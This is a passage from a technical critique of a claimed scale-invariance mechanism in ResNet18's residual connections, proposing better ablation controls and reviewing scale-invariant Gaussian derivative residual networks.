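The last row shows that a constant gap raises $R$ in block 2.1, where the accepted sets do more damage than the selected channels. $R$ can fall only if regression to the mean shrinks the gap enough to outweigh this. In the first example, accuracy drops by a sixth, from 60% to 50%, so the gap has to shrink by more than a sixth. It may not shrink that much if the same random sets do the most damage at every zoom. This is quite possible, especially at 10%, because the zoomed photographs are made from the same originals.

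So the screening does not prove that Longon's result is an artefact. These two problems can also explain only limited changes in $R$. A constant gap of one percentage point lowers $R$ by only 0.008 as accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, so a much larger drop in block 3.1 would need another cause. In block 2.1, regression to the mean can bring $R$ back towards 1, but should not take it below 1 if the selected channels are of average importance. A value clearly below 1 would suggest that these channels matter more than average, though perhaps at every size.

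The $R$ value at every zoom is compared with the same unzoomed baseline. If the screening has inflated that baseline, all the zoomed values will look low, so the lower $R$ at each zoom should not be counted as a separate confirmation.

Ten random sets are also too few for a strong statistical test. Even without screening, a selected set that was no different from a random one would have a 1 in 11 chance of showing the largest relative loss under zoom, so the lowest possible p-value in one block is about 0.09. The random sets also overlap. Two sets of 23 channels drawn from the other 105 in block 2.1 share five channels on average.

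A better analysis would use many more random sets of channels, perhaps a thousand, without rejecting any. We would remove each set in turn, plot the network's accuracy on zoomed photographs against its accuracy on unzoomed ones, and fit a curve to all the points. If the selected set fell below the curve, removing it would do more harm under zoom than expected from its harm without zoom. This would compare the selected channels with random sets that are equally harmful at the original size, so regression to the mean would affect both alike.

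The experiment could also use better control channels. Channels that pass Longon's ratio test combine two substantial inputs, which may make them more active and more important than channels dominated by one input. The best controls would therefore be channels that pass the ratio test but fail the doubling test, since these also combine two inputs but show no sign of pairing a small feature with a larger version of it.

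### What else changes when a photograph is enlarged

If Longon's percentages refer to the photograph's width, the zooms have these effects:

| Width removed | Enlargement | Area that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× | 81% |
| 20% | 1.25× | 64% |
| 30% | 1.43× | 49% |
| 40% | 1.67× | 36% |
| 50% | 2× | 25% |

At the strongest zoom, three quarters of the scene is cut off and the rest is blurred, so the selected channels might help the network cope with missing surroundings or blur rather than with changes in size.

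Two further sets of images would separate these effects. The first would keep the object at its original size but cover everything outside the central quarter of the photograph. The second would shrink the photograph to half its width and enlarge it again, which blurs it without cropping it or changing the object's size. If the selected channels matter for size itself, removing them should do unusual harm only on the zoomed photographs.

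The mildest zooms may also make some photographs easier, since they bring objects closer to their average training size. Objects reach that size at a zoom of about 1.25 with the usual central crop, or about 1.43 if the software fits the whole photograph into the input. In either case, all the zooms are within the range of enlargements that random cropping produces, so the experiment tests scale robustness rather than scale generalisation.

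A more worrying explanation is that the doubling test Longon used to select the channels could favour those that respond more strongly to coarse patterns. An enlarged photograph contains more coarse patterns, so such channels would matter more under zoom even if none of them was scale-invariant.

Testing on shrunken objects would help to show whether the selected channels are scale-invariant or just prefer coarse patterns. Removing scale-invariant channels should do extra damage at both small and large sizes, whereas removing channels that prefer coarse patterns should do extra damage only at large sizes. Objects pasted at controlled sizes, as in SI-Score, would make better test images than shrunken photographs.

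Rotation would be another useful control, because the selected channels may help with any photograph that is hard to classify. One could rotate the photographs by an angle that reduces the intact network's accuracy as much as a given zoom does. If removing the selected channels did as much extra harm on the rotated photographs as on the zoomed ones, the effect would have little to do with size.

Many of the channels that Longon removed may be false positives, since only seven of the 46 in block 3.1 passed both years' tests. If most of the other 39 are ordinary channels, they would dilute the result, so the effect might be small even if the mechanism is real. Removing only the seven that passed both tests, and comparing the effect with that of removing many random sets of seven, would be a sharper test. The effect would probably be smaller overall, but it should be more specific to changes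 in size.

### Ablation results from other networks

There are good reasons not to assume that a channel with a striking property is important. Morcos and colleagues studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a channel prefers one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity across all other classes. A channel that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for every other class has a selectivity of 0.8.

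When Morcos and colleagues removed channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the highly selective channels were no more important than the others. In the CIFAR-10 networks, they tended to be less important, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and the effect of removal. Scale invariance is a different property, so this result does not predict what Longon should find, but it shows that finding scale-invariant channels is weak evidence that the network depends on them.

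Later results are mixed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that removed many units together and found selectivity to be beneficial, contrary to what single-unit ablation had suggested. In another study, removing units that respond strongly to one orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective units. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to redundancy between units.

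Longon's experiment removes many channels together, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The remaining channels do not adapt to the removal, since the network's weights are fixed, but some of them may already respond to the same features at the same sizes. If so, $R$ might change very little even though the removed channels normally contribute a lot.

Residual networks may be especially prone to misleading results. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied a language model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then restored one stream and measured the change again. Their score is the fraction of the damage that the restored stream repaired:

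$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with one stream restored}}{\text{change with both removed}}$$

When streams 0 and 2 were removed together, restoring only stream 0 repaired 80.61% of the damage on average, and restoring only stream 2 repaired 74.78%. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so each stream could compensate for much of the other's loss. The figures for streams 1 and 3 were less even, at 66.56% and 82.42%, although the two streams' activity was fairly similar. Removing one stream at a time would have understated how much the model relied on the information the paired streams shared.

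That model is a transformer with a more complicated kind of residual connection, so the percentages do not apply to ResNet18. The same method can still be used, because In and Pre are also two sources that are added together.

Overall accuracy may not show which classes an ablation harms. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit often hurts a few classes much more than the rest. The damage was more concentrated than when the study removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

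Longon's cylinder channels might likewise matter for cans and bottles but not for dogs. Averaging over 1,000 classes would then make a large effect on a few of them look small. Calculating $R$ for each class would be easy and would show whether the classes with the largest drops contain the features that the removed channels detect. To avoid picking out chance results, one would have to choose these classes in advance or confirm them on separate photographs.

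### Removing only In or only Pre

Even a large, well-controlled loss under zoom would not confirm Longon's mechanism. Overwriting Post removes the small and large versions of a feature together, so it cannot show that the network builds tolerance to size by adding them. Showing that would require removing one version and keeping the other.

We return to the invented cylinder channel from the doubling test, where In responds with 6 to a thin cylinder and 2 to the same cylinder at double size, while Pre responds with 1 and 4. The table shows Post when we replace either In or Pre with its average, which we take to be 1. The table also includes the invented channel that passes both of Longon's tests by adding cylinders and spots.

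| Channel and image | Intact | Pre replaced | In replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder channel, thin cylinder | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Cylinder channel, double size | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cylinder-and-spots channel, thin cylinder | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Cylinder-and-spots channel, double size | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 |

In the cylinder channel, replacing Pre halves the response to the large cylinder and leaves the response to the thin one unchanged, while replacing In mainly weakens the response to the thin one. In the cylinder-and-spots channel, replacing Pre has almost no effect on the response to either cylinder. Replacing Pre is the more informative test here because replacing In weakens the response to the thin cylinder in both channels.

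The same prediction applies to accuracy. Let $A(s)$ be the intact network's accuracy on objects of size $s$, and let $A_{-\text{Pre}}(s)$ and $A_{-\text{In}}(s)$ be its accuracy after replacing Pre or In in the selected channels. The losses are

$$L_{\text{Pre}}(s) = A(s) - A_{-\text{Pre}}(s), \qquad L_{\text{In}}(s) = A(s) - A_{-\text{In}}(s)$$

If Longon is right, $L_{\text{Pre}}$ should be greater for large objects and $L_{\text{In}}$ greater for small ones.

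The ablation should overwrite only the copy of In that travels along the residual connection. The block's convolutions also take In as input and use it to calculate Pre, so overwriting In at the start of the block would change both terms of the sum.

This test also needs a control, because In has a smaller receptive field than Pre in every channel. Removing In may therefore impair recognition of small objects more than large ones, even in channels that add unrelated features. The pattern should be clearly stronger in the selected channels than in the control channels, which pass the ratio test but fail the doubling test.

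The replacement should also stay close to normal activity, because ResNet18 is sensitive to changes in its residual sums. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) multiplied the residual terms of a trained ResNet18 by a factor and counted how often the network still made its original prediction.

| Scaling factor | Same prediction as the original |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 93.8% |
| 0.8 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% |

Nearly all the predictions changed with a factor of 0.5. Removing every In or every Pre in a block would probably disturb the network so much that the result would have little to do with object size. Replacing them with averages in a few selected channels is much less drastic. One should also check that accuracy at the original size stays reasonably high.

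As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test of In and Pre in ResNet18.

### Restoring and swapping activity

Peng and colleagues' restoring step can make the test of In and Pre easier to interpret. We would first replace both In and Pre in the selected channels, then restore one and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns at each object size. Restoring In should recover most of the loss for small objects, and restoring Pre should recover most of it for large ones. If restoring either one alone recovered most of the loss at every size, In and Pre would be largely redundant. Compared with removing one at a time, the only additional network needed is the one with both replaced, so this adds little work.

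Swapping activity between two sizes of the same photograph would test invariance more directly. Suppose we show the network a photograph enlarged to double size, but replace Post in the selected channels with what those channels produced for the original photograph. Since features move outwards when the photograph grows, we first have to take the central half of the original grid and stretch it to full size. For channel $c$, photograph $x$ and enlargement $T$, the swap is

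$$\text{Post}_c(Tx) \;\leftarrow\; T'\,\text{Post}_c(x)$$

where $T'$ crops and stretches the grid of activity in the same way that $T$ crops and stretches the photograph.

If a channel responds equally to small and large versions of a feature, the two sides are nearly identical and the swap should do almost no harm. If it responds to only one size, the swap gives later layers the wrong information. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of how networks work, similarly replaces activity with activity from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

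Swapping a channel's activity on an enlarged object for its activity at the original size may leave accuracy unchanged because the network does not rely on that channel. The evidence would be convincing if removing the selected channels clearly reduced accuracy on enlarged objects but the swap did not, and if swapping other, equally important channels reduced accuracy more.

Stretching a 7×7 grid to 14×14 blurs it, so the control channels need to be stretched in the same way. Units in block 3.1 also have wide receptive fields, so their activity for the original photograph may reflect surroundings that are missing from the enlarged version. Covering those surroundings in the original before recording the activity would solve this.

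### Training networks with and without residual connections

All of these tests alter a network after training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that any such test is limited because the network was trained with the removed unit present. The damage from removing the unit shows how much the finished network depends on it, but a network trained without it might have learned another solution.

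To test whether scale robustness requires residual connections, one would train matched networks with and without them and compare their accuracy on small and large objects. Eighteen layers is a convenient depth. In He and colleagues' original ImageNet experiments, the 18-layer network had an error rate of 27.88% with residual connections and 27.94% without them, so a difference in scale robustness would be hard to attribute to general accuracy. Removing the connections from much deeper networks makes them harder to train and the comparison less fair.

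Even at 18 layers, the starting weights and learning rate need care. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) notes that standard starting weights are designed for networks in which a residual connection stabilises early training. Removing the connection therefore changes early training as well as the architecture. The first version of the study's experiment on starting weights was confounded. The study concerns transformers, and ResNet18's batch normalisation may reduce the problem, but tuning each network separately and training several copies of each would still be wise.

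A small version of the experiment would take fairly little compute. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) ran a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 using a convolutional network with three stages of four blocks. Each network trained for only 15 passes through the data, with two runs per condition. The study measured how similar the weights of neighbouring layers were. It did not measure how well the networks handled objects of different sizes, but a similar setup could test both.

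If the network without residual connections were just as scale-robust, robustness would not require adding small and large features through those connections. ResNet18 might still use this mechanism, since two networks can solve the same problem in different ways. If the network without residual connections were less robust, that would support Longon's account. But residual connections also affect training and how features develop, so identifying the cause would still require the tests of In and Pre.

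One could also keep the connections and discourage the mechanism during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a study that tested class selectivity by penalising selective units during training instead of removing them afterwards. For scale invariance, the penalty could increase whenever a channel's In responds to a feature and its Pre responds to an enlarged version of it. If the penalty eliminated such pairs but the network remained equally accurate on small and large objects, the pairs would not be necessary. If accuracy fell at unusual sizes but not at ordinary ones, that would be good evidence that the pairs contribute to scale robustness, provided an equally strong penalty on unrelated pairs did not have the same effect.

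## Residual connections in a network built to be scale-invariant

Gaussian derivative networks are scale-invariant by design, with or without residual connections. *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Lindeberg, 2020) introduced them without residual connections. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) added the connections and made the networks deeper. Accuracy rose, but the invariance still comes from shared filters and pooling over sizes.

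### One set of weights for every filter size

Like steerable networks, Gaussian derivative networks build their filters from smooth curves, which can be stretched by any factor. The starting point is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of scale-space theory, whose width is a number σ. Its first derivatives respond to edges, and its second derivatives respond to bars and blobs. Each filter is a weighted sum of these derivatives:

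$$w_\sigma = \sigma\,(C_x g_x + C_y g_y) + \sigma^2\,(C_{xx} g_{xx} + 2C_{xy} g_{xy} + C_{yy} g_{yy})$$

Here $g_x$ is the horizontal first derivative of a Gaussian of width σ, $g_{xx}$ is the horizontal second derivative, and so on. Training sets the five weights $C$. Changing σ resizes the filter without changing those weights, so the same five weights define it at every size. The networks can therefore be very small, and Lindeberg's had about 16,000 or 38,000 weights.

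The factors σ and σ² compensate for the gentler slopes in an enlarged image. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 over 4 pixels, a slope of 0.25 per pixel. When the image doubles in size, the same rise takes 8 pixels and the slope falls to 0.125. A filter with σ = 1 multiplies the original slope by 1, and a filter with σ = 2 multiplies the new slope by 2, so both give 0.25. (Blurring lowers both values by the same proportion.)

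The residual version has 18 layers. The first and last are ordinary Gaussian derivative layers, and between them are eight residual blocks of two layers each. Instead of reducing the resolution, the network widens its filters by a fixed ratio $r$ from one block to the next:

$$\sigma_k = \sigma_0\, r^{\,k-1}$$

Perzanowski and Lindeberg set $r$ to 1.32 for the largest photographs, so the starting width $\sigma_0$ determines the width of every filter in the network.

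### Why adding the input preserves equivariance

The simplest residual block takes an input $f$, filters it, adds the input back and applies a ReLU:

$$M_\sigma(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(f(x) + (w_\sigma * f)(x)\big)$$

Let $f'$ be the same input enlarged by a factor $S$, so that $f'(Sx) = f(x)$. If the filter grows by the same factor, the claim is that the block's output for the enlarged input matches its original output at corresponding points:

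$$M'_{S\sigma}(Sx) = M_\sigma(x)$$

This is scale equivariance. To prove it, we can check the two terms of the sum separately.

The filtered term relies on a known property of Gaussian derivatives. In one dimension, the response of a derivative of order $n$ to the enlarged input is

$$\int (S\sigma)^n\, g^{(n)}(u'; S\sigma)\, f'(Sx - u')\, du'$$

Substituting $u' = Su$ produces three powers of $S$: $S^n$ from the factor in front, $S^{-(n+1)}$ from the stretched derivative, which is lower than the original, and $S$ from the change of variable. Their product is 1, so the response equals the original response at $x$. The same holds for any weighted sum of derivatives, provided the weights $C$ stay the same.

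The residual term is simpler, because $f'(Sx) = f(x)$ by definition. Both terms therefore have the same values as before at corresponding points, and so does their sum. The ReLU acts on each point separately, so it preserves this equality.

The network's actual blocks contain two filtering steps, but the argument applies to each in turn. Each block then passes an enlarged version of its original output to the next block, whose filters have grown by the same factor because all the widths are multiples of $\sigma_0$. Batch normalisation does not affect the result.

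Adding the input preserves the equivariance because the two terms change with size in the same way. It does not help produce the equivariance, since the proof holds for any weights, with or without the residual term.

The proof assumes a continuous image, but a real network must approximate the derivatives by differences between neighbouring pixels. The smallest $\sigma_0$ in the main experiments is about 0.35 pixels, so the approximation is probably worst for small objects.

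### From six copies to one answer

Perzanowski and Lindeberg run six copies of the network on each image, with the same weights but different values of $\sigma_0$, from 0.35 to 2 in steps of √2. They call each copy a scale channel, although only the filters change size between copies, not the image. When a photograph doubles in size, the scores for each class shift by two channels.

Pooling over the copies with any rule that ignores the order of the scores turns this equivariance into invariance, as in FovMax and FovAvg. As in those networks, the invariance is exact only for enlargements by a whole number of steps, each a factor of √2 here, and only while the important scores stay within the range of the copies.

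Perzanowski and Lindeberg compared three such rules. If $z_i$ is the score that copy $i$ gives a class, the three results are

$$\max_i z_i, \qquad \frac{1}{6}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The last rule, *logsumexp*, is a smooth approximation to the maximum. The table applies all three to invented scores for one image.

| Class | Scores from the six copies | Maximum | Average | Logsumexp |
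|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 | 6.01 |
| Truck | 5.5, 5.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5.5 | 1.83 | 6.20 |
| Ship | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.79 |

The frog scores highest under the maximum, the ship under the average and the truck under logsumexp. Logsumexp stays close to the maximum but is somewhat higher when two copies both score a class highly, which is useful if an object's size falls between the two copies' scales.

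Perzanowski and Lindeberg consider logsumexp the most reliable of the three because it trained well on all their main datasets. Taking the maximum seemed more sensitive to the loss of detail in small images. Averaging seemed to need extra copies at the large end of the range.

Logsumexp may do better because it spreads each training image's adjustment to the weights for a class over all the copies that give high scores, while the maximum makes the adjustment through only one copy. However, the differences at the training size were small. On the hardest dataset, the three rules averaged between 88.2% and 89.5%, with a standard deviation between training runs of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

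### Training at one size and testing over a fourfold range

In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) made rescaled versions of CIFAR-10 and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothes on a black background. The training images keep their original size, and the test images come in nine sizes, from half to double the original.

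For the residual networks, they added the STL-10 dataset. They removed about 10% of the images, mostly because of artificial borders or poor quality, which left 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,600 for testing.

The results below are averages over five training runs. The comparison is with the 2024 networks, which have no residual connections.

| Dataset | Accuracy at training size | Gain over the 2024 networks at that size | Accuracy at other sizes |
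|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | about 1.5 points | Nearly constant, with a small drop for small images |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2–92.5% | about 7 points | Up to 12 points above the 2024 networks for large images and up to 8.5 for small ones |
| STL-10 | 88.2–89.5% | not tested | No drop up to double size with maximum or logsumexp; 9–11.5 points lower at half size |

The STL-10 results are impressive for a network trained on so few photographs, but the borders of the test images make them harder to interpret. Every test image is 192 pixels wide. A photograph at double size fills the frame, while one at half size covers a sixteenth of it and mirrored copies fill the rest. When Perzanowski and Lindeberg cropped away these borders at the original size, accuracy rose by about 3 points. Accuracy may therefore have stayed constant from original to double size because the disappearance of the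 borders offset a small loss from the change in size. The borders may also explain part of the drop at half size.

The training photographs already show objects at somewhat different sizes, so the test on STL-10 is less strict than the one on Fashion-MNIST.

The networks also did well on the traffic signs and aerial views from STIR, the benchmark by Altstidl and colleagues. These two sets have only 25 training examples per class. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained separate networks on the smallest, middle and largest third of the 48 sizes and tested each network on all 48. Accuracy on the training sizes was only slightly better than in the 2024 networks, but it varied less across the other sizes. It also varied less than in the three best networks that Altstidl and colleagues had tested. That comparison slightly favours the Gaussian derivative networks, because Altstidl and colleagues gave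 their networks similar numbers of weights, whereas Perzanowski and Lindeberg chose the number that worked best for theirs.

As in FovMax, the copy that contributed most to the answer changed with the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, doubling the image size shifted the main contribution to copies with filters about twice as wide. The pattern was less sharp on STL-10, where the network takes each copy's highest score from anywhere in the image. Images of the copies' activity suggest a reason, as copies with narrow filters often responded to details such as paws and mouths, while copies with wide filters responded to heads and torsos. For a bird, the copy with the narrowest filters of the three shown responded to the background.

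### Depth and residual connections changed together

The gain of 7 points on CIFAR-10 may not come entirely from the residual connections. The residual networks have 18 layers, compared with 6 in the 2024 networks. They also trained with *label smoothing*, which sets the training target slightly below complete certainty in one class. Perzanowski and Lindeberg do not list label smoothing among the training techniques they added in 2024, and it improved accuracy in most of the later tests.

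Perzanowski and Lindeberg argue that their network needed residual connections because very deep networks are hard to train without them. That is reasonable in general, but 18 layers may be too few for it to matter, since He and colleagues' 18-layer networks had almost identical error rates with and without residual connections. An 18-layer Gaussian derivative network without them might therefore also train well, but Perzanowski and Lindeberg do not report results for one.

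Such a comparison would need some care, because residual connections do more in these networks than make training easier. Every derivative filter gives zero when its input is uniform, so the filters pass on differences but not the overall level of activity. In the middle of the network, the residual connections carry that level forward, so removing them would lose this information as well as make training harder.

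Adding a *zero-order term* to the filters could avoid the problem. This term is a blurred version of the input, with no derivative taken. Perzanowski and Lindeberg added it in every layer except the first and found that the network remained scale-equivariant. The best test would compare 18-layer networks with and without residual connections, using the zero-order term in both.

There is also little evidence about how an ordinary residual network compares, because none was tested on the rescaled images. On STL-10 images at their usual sizes, a wide residual network with 11 million weights was 88.5% accurate. A single copy of the Gaussian derivative network, with 2.1 million weights, was 88.1% accurate without label smoothing and 89.4% with it. These figures show that the Gaussian filters do little harm to accuracy at those sizes.

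The nearest substitute is DISCO, a scale-equivariant design by Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders. One version uses a wide residual network with about five times as many weights as the Gaussian derivative network. On CIFAR-10, this version was nearly 4 percentage points more accurate than the Gaussian derivative network at the training size, but less accurate once the image size differed from the training size by a factor of about √2. It did very poorly on larger images.

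A shallower DISCO network, with three convolutional layers, varied less in accuracy across sizes. Perzanowski and Lindeberg do not know why the deeper version failed, but suggest that the mirrored borders or unsuitable settings may have contributed. They tried several ranges of filter sizes for DISCO, with little improvement. The deeper network's failure shows that a network can have residual connections and some built-in scale equivariance and still generalise poorly to new sizes.

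### Which parts the ablations remove

*Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* includes several ablations, but most of them involved training a new network with a changed design or training procedure.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One copy instead of six | Drops sharply away from the training size |
| Zero-order term added | On STL-10, about 3 points higher at the original size and 6 at double size; on CIFAR-10, higher at the original size but less even across sizes; slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST |
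| Cheaper filters in the later layers | On CIFAR-10, up to 6 points lower for large images; on STL-10, 2–4 points higher with maximum or logsumexp |
| No label smoothing | Usually lower with maximum or logsumexp |
| One copy in early training, then six | Higher for small images, mixed results for large ones |

The more efficient filters are *depthwise-separable*. They filter each feature channel separately, then mix the channels with 1×1 weights. This cuts the number of weights on STL-10 from 2.07 million to 669,000. The smaller network also trained for longer (170 passes through the data instead of 119), so the filters may have contributed little to its higher accuracy on STL-10.

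The comparison of one copy with six is the most useful for judging residual connections, because the network with one copy has all its residual connections but lacks the other copies and the pooling over them. Its accuracy fell further the more the test size differed from the training size, on all three datasets. Residual connections alone were therefore not enough for scale generalisation in this design.

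None of these ablations removes the residual connections. The best evidence on whether the connections are needed comes from Lindeberg's original networks, which had none and still recognised handwritten digits at sizes absent from their training. Together with the proof, this shows that scale invariance does not require residual addition.

### Retraining and altering a trained network

Longon altered a trained ResNet18, so the results show what that network uses. Most ablations of Gaussian derivative networks retrain the altered network, so they show which designs work. A drop in accuracy in one kind of experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes results from the other.

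Perzanowski and Lindeberg added copies to trained networks but did not remove any. Because all the copies share the same weights, a new copy needs no training. In several cases, adding a copy with $\sigma_0$ of about 2.4, wider than any used in training, improved accuracy on the larger images. This is direct evidence that the range of copies affects which sizes a trained network can recognise. In another test, adding copies between the existing ones brought only slight gains.

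The reverse experiment, which would be just as easy, is to find the copy that usually determines the answer for photographs at double size, leave it out of the pooling and measure accuracy at every size. Accuracy should fall most for large photographs, although the neighbouring copies would probably make up for some of the loss. Leaving out a copy should not disturb the network much in other ways, because training already randomly omitted some copies' scores.

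Suppose we instead overwrite a few channels of the input that a residual connection carries past one block, using the same constant in all six copies. A constant does not change when the image is enlarged, so the network remains scale-equivariant. Any drop in accuracy should therefore be about the same at every size within the network's range. In this design, the residual connections can matter a great deal for recognition without being responsible for tolerance to size.

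### Could a single copy combine sizes too?

Longon's account of ResNet18 is compatible with the success of Gaussian derivative networks, because ResNet18 has neither filters shared across sizes nor pooling over copies. The addition of small and large features might even develop inside a single copy of the residual Gaussian derivative network. In the later blocks for STL-10, each block increases the accumulated filter width by about 30%, so the two terms of each sum cover areas of different sizes, as In and Pre do in ResNet18. The equivariance proof holds for any weights, including weights that make In respond to a small wheel and Pre to a larger one.

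The network with one copy would be a good one to test, because it has no pooling over sizes to hide the effect. Its accuracy fell less steeply on STL-10 than on the other two datasets. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suggest this is because the training photographs already show objects at various sizes. The network could have used that variety to learn separate detectors for small and large objects, or to pair small and large features in the same channel. Replacing In and Pre one at a time in the trained network and measuring its response to objects of different sizes could distinguish between these explanations.
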